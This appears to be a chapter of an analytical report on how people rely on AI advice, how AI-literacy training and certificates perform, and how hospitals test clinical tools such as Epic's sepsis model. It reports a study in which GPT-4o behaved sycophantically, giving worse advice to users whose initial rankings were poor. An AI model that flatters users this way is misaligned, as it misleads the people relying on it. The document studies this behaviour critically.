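A simpler way to study general knowledge of AI is to measure what people already know. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The participants then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After ten rounds, they answered questions about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

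People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short course could make complete beginners rely on AI more.

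But the survey didn't train its participants, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, any of which could explain the curve. The outcome also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the experts at the end of the curve may have been rejecting good advice along with bad. Participants also got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50%, so they had little reason to stick to their first answer.

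Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where students learn about AI and making decisions in combat. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, and the public did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

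The researchers think the academy's training may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the other group, and people who can do a task have less need of advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in that analysis, which weakens the case that lessons about AI made the difference. The academy's selection of students and the three years between the two surveys could also have contributed.

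More encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. A deployer would like its staff to respond to evidence about a system as the cadets did.

People may understand that a system is uncertain and still follow its recommendations. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that participants followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, saw that the system's confidence was very low and had the expertise to understand what that meant.

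Medical students also had trouble judging whether AI had helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Sixty-five improved, 26 got worse and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. Those who got worse thus noticed the AI's influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was good. Every student attended the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture helped.

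### Teaching where a system fails

In a 2021 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave some participants a brief lesson on how a machine-learning model may perform worse on data unlike the data it learned from. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), the lesson reduced people's overreliance on the model for unfamiliar data. A hospital could similarly teach its staff that a tool may perform worse on patients unlike those its developers studied.

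Chiang and Yin (2022) compared several kinds of short lesson in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Their conclusion, which He and colleagues quote, was that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". A hospital has to train whoever is on the rota, and such tutorials may not help all of them.

People may learn a system's weaknesses better from examples than from a description. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposes a way to choose the examples. It assumes that a person facing a new case recalls the most similar example from the lesson and trusts the AI if it was right on that example. An algorithm picks a small set of examples that would lead such a person to the right decision on as many cases as possible.

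For the deterioration tool, the set might include a patient on beta blockers whom the tool missed and a similar patient not taking them whom it flagged. A nurse comparing the two could work out what made the difference. Ten examples chosen at random from the ward would probably include no misses.

Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on online workers who answered questions with an AI's help. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better, but they may have been more able or attentive to begin with, so the lessons may not explain the difference. A hospital using the method would need to test whether nurses had understood the examples, not just record that they had seen them. The teaching material in a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), includes rules written in ordinary language, which may leave less for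 the learner to work out.

These findings fit the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which short descriptions helped people catch an AI's failures, and the games with Marvin, in which finding a pattern without help could take dozens of rounds. But someone has to know the pattern before they can teach it, so a hospital that has never measured its tool's misses can't train its staff to recognize them.

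### Teaching people about their own ability

Deciding whether to trust advice also depends on how good your own judgement is. A study by He and colleagues tested a tutorial on this with 249 online participants, who answered difficult logic questions with help from an AI that was right on four out of every six. Everyone answered six questions, then four, then another six. For some participants, the middle four served as a tutorial that gave the right answer to each question and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

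People who had misjudged their scores judged them better after the tutorial. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. Its effect on how they used the AI appeared to depend on which way they had been wrong:

| | Had overrated themselves (50 people) | Had underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46% before, 51% after | 73% before, 55% after |
| Adopted the AI's right answer when wrong at first | 24% before, 36% after | 68% before, 45% after |
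| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% before, 52% after | 72% before, 30% after |

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made people who had underrated themselves feel superior to the AI. Chance explains much of the pattern at least as well. Someone who expects to get four questions right and happens to get six counts as having underrated themselves, and will probably do worse on the next six questions with or without the tutorial. The reverse is true of people who had an unlucky start. A fairer test compares everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and in that comparison the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

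*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people could learn the same skill by watching an AI. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type of cell associated with cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then alongside an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without the AI. Everyone saw the same AI, but the researchers displayed its predictions differently to three groups. One group saw probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and the third saw only its verdicts.

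Among people who saw the cautious probabilities, calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041 on a standard measure, while it hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, so the cautious display mainly made people less sure of themselves and didn't noticeably improve their ability to recognise cells.

This is probably because an AI with 94% accuracy has to express near certainty most of the time for its confidence to match its results. The novices were right only about 70% of the time and were already too confident, so the AI's confidence was a poor model for their own. A hospital may therefore want one display for training and another for the ward, where doctors need to know how reliable the tool is. Better-calibrated people might also be better at deciding when to follow advice, but the study didn't check this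 because its final test had no AI.

### Warnings and lessons about flattery

The largest recent trials of AI literacy concern persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a language model set up to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that such models make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Telling some participants which side the model would argue for had no clear additional effect.

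The halving is small in absolute terms. Without a warning, attitudes moved about eight points on a 100-point scale, and when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning's effect was only about two points. The trial shows that a warning makes people harder to persuade. But its questions had no right answer, so it could not test whether a warning helps people resist wrong advice and still accept right advice, as a doctor needs to do.

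*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people play a language model going through its training. Among 274 participants, players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. If half the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. Players were less likely to hand money to an AI that asked for it without giving a reason, but they were also less likely to donate to a children's charity.

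*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) used a task closer to real work. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in an imaginary emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. When people started with a poor ranking, the model gave them worse advice.

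Between tasks, everyone watched a short video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. With the second group, the model was less likely to repeat a person's wrong item in the same place in the ranking. But it repeated just as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no better.

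Of these trials, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a lesson in checking, and the result is discouraging. But the trial was small, and both groups had heard about sycophancy, so it tested only the value of the extra detail. The participants also had no independent source to check the model against. A doctor with a patient's record does have one, and consulting it is a much better check than asking the same model for more evidence.

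### What to teach, and how to test it

On this evidence, a hospital should spend most of its training time on the known failures of the tools it uses, with examples of each, and teach them close to when staff will need the lesson. One trial with doctors also gives some support for cues attached to individual answers. General lessons have the weakest support for helping people catch wrong advice, but a short warning takes so little time that it is still worth including. Practice in checking answers against an independent source seems sensible, but none of these trials tested it separately.

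It is also unclear how long the effects of training last. Most of the experiments measured people's decisions in the same session as the lesson. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the longest follow-up, a survey by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students over 12 months of hospital rotations. The survey tracked how the students' use of AI, AI literacy and critical thinking changed together. It wasn't a trial, so it can't show that training caused any of the changes.

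None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to a course or no course and then gave both groups wrong AI advice. None compared general lessons, lessons about one system, and practice in checking AI advice, and none measured patient outcomes.

The first gap would not be expensive to fill. Researchers could train half the doctors at the start, promise the others the same course afterwards, and give half of each group partly wrong advice. With 44 doctors, Qazi and colleagues measured the loss from planted errors to within about 5.7 points either way. With 88 doctors in four equal groups and similar variation in scores, researchers could measure the difference between trained and untrained doctors' losses to within about eight points (5.7 × √2). They could then detect a reduction in the loss from 28 points to 14, but not from 18 to 14.

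The researchers could test the same doctors again six months later, and after any update to the tool, to find out how often the hospital would have to repeat the lesson.

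## What certificates for products, people and organisations attest

A hospital that can't tell whether its training worked may rely on certificates instead. It can buy a certified tool, hire a certified specialist and apply for a certificate of its own. Product assessors examine a tool before it goes on sale, exam boards test what a candidate knows, and accreditors look at how an organisation manages its tools. A hospital could have all three and still not know how many deteriorating patients its tool misses.

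### Products under the EU's AI Act

When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems begin, in December 2027 at the earliest, a provider will have to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling such a system. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, training data and human oversight.

For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, the provider does the assessment itself. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider has to repeat the tests. A provider that cheats risks a fine, but a bank that buys credit-scoring software on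 this basis is still relying on the seller's own assessment. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* allows the Commission to require outside assessment of these systems later.

The deterioration tool would usually get more scrutiny because it is a medical device. EU device law normally requires such software to be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. Under the 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the AI Act, that assessment also covers the Act's requirements. The notified body can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. Existing notified bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's rules for medical devices begin to apply. But if device law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, the amendments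 don't require outside assessment just because the product includes high-risk AI.

### Clearance by the FDA

In the United States, the FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route doesn't require prospective testing, in which researchers try the device on new patients instead of old records. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, concludes that clearance does not prove clinical benefit.

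Researchers have counted the evidence behind cleared devices in several ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined FDA documents for devices cleared up to 2023. Hayes (2025) describes a similar count in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. HealthDay (2026) reported the main figures from the newest count, Abulibdeh and colleagues' *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

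| Source | Devices | Evidence counted | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | Any details of a study | 368 (53%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | A randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| Hayes | 903 | A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A link to a registered prospective trial | about 34 (2.5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | An evaluation of clinical effectiveness | 3 (0.2%) |

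So more than half of the devices had been studied in some way, but hardly any had a trial showing that patients did better. The last two figures may be a little low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and published results through automated searches, so they would have missed any trial that both methods missed.

Some devices don't need such a trial. If software measures the volume of a tumour, a study on stored scans can show whether it measures correctly. An alarm does need a trial, because it only helps if a nurse responds well, and stored records can't show how the nurse would have responded.

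The studies are also small for a hospital's purposes. Among the devices whose documents gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If half of those patients deteriorate and a tenth of those who deteriorate take beta blockers, the study includes 15 such patients. A tool that caught eight of the 15 could have a true sensitivity from about 27% to 79% in that group. Few buyers would see this result, since only 31 of the 691 devices had documents that described the patients' demographics.

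Clearance doesn't prevent later problems either. Of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been involved in 182 recall events, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that recalls were more likely for devices with missing information about their clinical studies. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no difference. These are correlations, and companies that document their studies well may also build better software. Still, a buyer can easily check whether the FDA summary describes a study, and should worry if it doesn't.

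### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular review by management. An outside certification body audits the organisation in full every three years and makes shorter visits each year in between.

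The auditors examine the process, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for any system. They could certify a company whose tool misses one deteriorating patient in ten if the company recorded the risk, had a manager accept it and reviewed the decision every year. A competitor whose tool misses one in 20 could fail for keeping no records. Net Health (2026), which sells software to healthcare providers, announced its certificate in June. Its customers could infer from the certificate that somebody at the company was responsible for AI risks, but they still had to ask how often its products were wrong.

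### Accreditation for hospitals

Hospitals can also apply for certificates written for healthcare. The Joint Commission launched one in June 2026 that covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026). The launch announcement gives no renewal period. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to qualify.

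The review examines more than written policies. Joel Klein, the group's chief digital officer, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer chose an AI tool from the group's inventory and asked for the vendor contract, the risk assessment and the data behind the decision to buy it. The reviewer then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more piece of data, like a blood count. Klein has an obvious interest in praising the process, but such interviews could reveal a nurse who believes that the tool works on children.

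But reviewers can trace only some of the tools. If a hospital has 60 tools and manages five of them badly, a reviewer who picks three at random has a 77% chance of missing all five. The method depends partly on the hospital not knowing which tools the reviewer will pick, so that it has to prepare them all.

The Joint Commission also leaves many decisions to the hospital. Its officials told Healthcare Dive that they had dropped plans to prescribe who sits on the governing committee, because in a small clinic the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. One official, asked whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needs formal oversight, replied, "It's up to you." This flexibility makes the certificate realistic for small hospitals, which have the most trouble testing tools themselves. But two certified hospitals may monitor the same tool very differently, so a patient can't infer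 much about the quality of the monitoring from the certificate.

URAC, another American accreditor, had accredited eight organisations for healthcare AI by September 2026. Its announcement describes them as working in areas such as pharmacy, online mental health care and medical review, and describes none as a hospital. URAC tells hospitals that its accreditation helps ensure their AI tools are "safe, ethical, effective", but says at the foot of the same page that it doesn't certify a system's safety or effectiveness.

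The accreditation scheme for radiology departments that the American College of Radiology announced on 1 December 2026 comes closest to covering what a deployer needs to know. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), assessors will examine a department's governance and staff training, and whether it tests each tool locally before use and monitors it afterwards. The scheme will also cover some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. Ten pilot sites start in early 2027, so no department has yet earned the accreditation. The scheme goes further than the college's earlier programme, in which departments attested to their own compliance, as the American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI* explains. When that programme began, a college official said that even FDA-cleared products need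 local testing, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* reported.

### Credentials for people

A leading credential for individuals is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals introduced in 2024. Candidates take a 100-question multiple-choice exam. The 2025 syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, how to govern AI development, and how to govern its deployment and use. Holders renew the credential every two years by completing further education, without retaking the exam.

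Someone who passes the exam should know what the AI Act requires of a deployer and what to put in a contract with a vendor. This is useful on a purchasing committee, where someone needs to ask whether anyone has tested the tool. But the exam doesn't cover any particular hospital's tool, and candidates never have to spot a wrong recommendation.

Radiologists can take a more specific course. The Radiological Society of North America began offering a certificate in September 2026 for online training in evaluating and using imaging AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026). The training covers imaging AI in general, so a radiologist would still need to learn how the tool in her own department fails.

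Certification is much more specific for airline pilots. To fly a large jet such as the Boeing 737, a pilot needs both a licence and a *type rating* for that type of aircraft. Candidates study the aircraft's systems and must handle failures in a simulator while an examiner watches. Under EU rules the rating lasts a year, and the pilot must pass another check to keep it.

A similar rating for nurses might cover the third version of the deterioration tool. The test would include a patient on beta blockers who is getting worse while the tool gives no alert, and the nurse would pass only if she called a doctor. A hospital couldn't require a rating for every tool, because a doctor may use dozens, whereas an airline pilot normally flies one type of aircraft at a time. It could require one for the few tools whose errors are most likely to kill someone.

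### The Boeing 737 MAX

Type ratings depend on the manufacturer telling examiners what matters about an aircraft. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft, and the pilots had the required ratings. But neither the manuals nor the training had mentioned MCAS, a system that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

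MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as one of the factors that contributed to the crash. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before and had landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used. They didn't fully record what had happened, so the next crew and the maintenance staff didn't learn of it.

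The US House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), explains why the pilots knew so little. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed it. The FAA kept the MAX under the existing 737 rating and accepted a computer-based course on the differences.

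Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. It raised the maximum distance the system could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training standards. As a result, the group approved the training without knowing about the more powerful version of MCAS.

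A hospital that buys an AI tool depends on the tool's provider in much the same way. The provider knows the most about the tool's failures, but may lose sales if it discloses a weakness that requires expensive training.

Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions for handling this kind of failure, but in March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required, but couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed, and later switched the motor back on. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond correctly, without testing how they would cope with all the alarms a failed sensor sets off. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA required Boeing to make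 MCAS compare two sensors and required pilots to train in a simulator.

### Whether certificates reduce errors

There seems to be no published study linking an AI certificate of any kind to better decisions or fewer errors. The Joint Commission and URAC cited none when they announced their schemes and first certificates. It is too early to expect one for hospitals, because the first Joint Commission certificate is less than six months old. The recall studies can't show whether certifying products makes a difference, because they included only devices the FDA had authorised and so had no unauthorised devices for comparison.

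*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals that had ordinary accreditation from private bodies, such as the Joint Commission, with hospitals that only state inspectors had reviewed. It found that private accreditation wasn't associated with lower mortality, and was associated with only slightly fewer readmissions. Accreditation for AI is narrower and could do better, but nobody should assume that it does.

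A simple comparison of certified and uncertified hospitals would overstate the benefit of certification, since hospitals that already manage AI well are likely to apply first. For a fairer comparison, researchers could measure how often staff catch wrong AI output at the ten sites in the radiology college's pilot, before the review and a year later, and take the same measurements at the same times at ten similar departments still waiting to apply.

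### After the model changes

Even a reliable certificate may soon describe an old version of the system. Reviewing the system again after every small fix would delay repairs, so regulators have to decide which changes require a new review.

| Certificate | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|
| AI Act conformity assessment | New assessment only after a "substantial modification" |
| FDA clearance | New review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved it in advance |
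| ISO/IEC 42001 | No new audit; auditors may ask at the next visit how the organisation handled the change |
| Joint Commission | The hospital should record the change |
| Governance credential | Nothing |
| Pilot's type rating, for comparison | The regulator decides what extra training a changed aircraft requires |

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A provider can therefore describe some changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment. The FDA can similarly approve plans for future changes.

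Both regimes check for changes that might make a product unsafe or take it outside its approved use. But a more accurate version can leave a hospital worse off, as in the earlier example, where an update introduced errors in cases where nurses had learned to trust the tool. An assessor comparing overall accuracy would approve that update, and every certificate would remain valid.

The general-purpose model that drafts discharge letters usually has no product certificate. Its provider may replace it several times a year, so a type rating for each version would be out of date almost as soon as staff had earned it. The hospital can still issue its own approval for the specific version it tested and require the provider by contract to give notice before changing the model. The approval would then lapse on the day of the change, and someone would have to decide whether to renew it.

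## Checks of AI systems at the places that use them

Before a hospital can responsibly approve a version of an AI tool for its wards, someone has to test that version on the hospital's own patients. This is usually called *local validation*.

### Testing a tool in five steps

For the deterioration tool, the hospital could proceed as follows.

1. *Choose the cases.* The hospital takes every adult who stayed on its general wards during a set period, including the dull cases. If 2% deteriorate, 5,000 patients will include about 100 who did, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points either way.
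2. *Fix the outcome and the threshold.* Before anyone sees results, staff write down what counts as deterioration, how early the alarm must come, whether they are counting patients or alarms, and which score triggers an alarm. If they make these choices afterwards, they may pick the ones that flatter the tool.
3. *Compare groups.* This takes far more data. To measure a sensitivity of about 50% to within ten points, the hospital needs 96 deteriorating patients on beta blockers. If a tenth of deteriorating patients take them, that means 48,000 patients in all.
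4. *Run the tool silently.* The tool scores current patients for a few months, but nobody on the ward sees the scores. This shows whether it copes with live data, such as blood results that arrive late. Once the alarms are live, they change what they are supposed to predict. If a nurse answers an alarm and prevents a cardiac arrest, the records will show a false alarm.
5. *Monitor for drift*, meaning a change in performance over time. Misses alone are a slow signal. With 250 patients a month, five deteriorate, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% adds only one miss a month. The number of alarms and the spread of test results going into the tool can reveal a problem sooner, as they did at Clalit.

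### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

The best-known local check tested a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to a large share of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on past patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

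According to a press summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the study covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The researchers set the alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. That is about 6,900 stays with alerts, of which 843, or roughly one in eight, involved sepsis.

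Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction tool reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that doctors have already acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. A careful buyer might have spotted the odd definition in the documentation, but would still have had to test the tool to learn how much difference it made.

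Results elsewhere were sometimes worse. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

### What the second version changed

All of that concerns Epic's original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as trained locally and on a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

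In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
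|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 was a fair guide to performance this time, but it would not have helped sites set the threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases with Emory's threshold score of 37, and Emory's staff would have had more false alerts with Michigan's 14.

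The last row of the table also depends on the hospital. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so its usefulness depends partly on how fast the laboratory works. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the other 70, so it gave useful warning in about 42 of every 100 cases. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases unaided, because those patients became so ill so soon, but a hospital that expected the tool to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

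A hospital also has to test what a tool adds to its own doctors' judgement. Wong and colleagues ended the prediction window earlier, at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

The researchers compared the model's performance across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it did clearly better or worse than that group's rate of sepsis would predict. They did not compare patients by medication, so they could have missed a weakness like our tool's trouble with beta blockers.

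False alerts were still a burden. A hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

The 2026 results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it was already in use. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt both, and so help create the case it had predicted. The definition also left out patients whose sepsis was never treated, the ones a hospital would most want the tool to find. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts and couldn't switch them off. A hospital buying its first such tool should run it silently before staff depend on it. The study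 wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues drew the local testing figures quoted earlier, 61% of hospitals for accuracy and 44% for bias, from a 2023 survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 2,425 American hospitals took part and that 65% used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own models. A poor rural hospital may need the test more than a teaching hospital, because its patients may differ most from the ones the provider studied.

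ONC published more favorable results from the same series of surveys. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after installation.

Much of the difference seems to come from how many of its models a hospital must have tested to be counted. For 2023, the year Nong and colleagues studied, ONC reports 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, but these figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. If we count only hospitals that tested all or most of them, the figures fall to 63% and 44%, almost exactly what Nong and colleagues found. By 2024 these lower figures had risen to 71% and 57%, which is real progress if the hospitals' answers are accurate.

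There are reasons to doubt them. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said they had not. 21% didn't know whether they had tested for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested the sepsis alert, the nurses who respond to it probably don't either.

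A hospital could also answer yes whether it had followed all five steps above or only looked through a few dozen records one afternoon. The survey didn't collect the results of the testing, so it can't show whether any hospital changed a threshold or dropped a tool because of them. Only 51% of hospitals replied. ONC adjusted for size, ownership and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for the possibility that hospitals proud of their testing were more likely to reply.

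ONC also found that 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. This may mean that the systems are checked thoroughly, or that each body assumes another one did the test, which is Bovens's problem of many hands.

### What Medicare found when it checked its vendors

Self-reports are less informative than records of actual checks, which buyers rarely publish. A lawsuit has made public one large set of these records, on WISeR, the Medicare pilot that pays vendors a share of the savings from refused treatment. Since January 2026, six companies have used AI to assess doctors' requests for 13 kinds of treatment in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is critical of the pilot, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it. About 1,000 pages became public in September.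 Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced over 800 more in October.

The records show that CMS found serious problems within weeks. By the end of March, it had written to four of the six companies, as Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three.
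- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
- Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of refusals made CMS question whether it was following the rules.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed even an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review.

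One failure was foreseeable about a month before the launch, when, according to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the start, so the company proposed to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A hospital can learn from this to write a contract that schedules the test before the launch date, since a buyer that has already announced the date has little room to act on a bad result.

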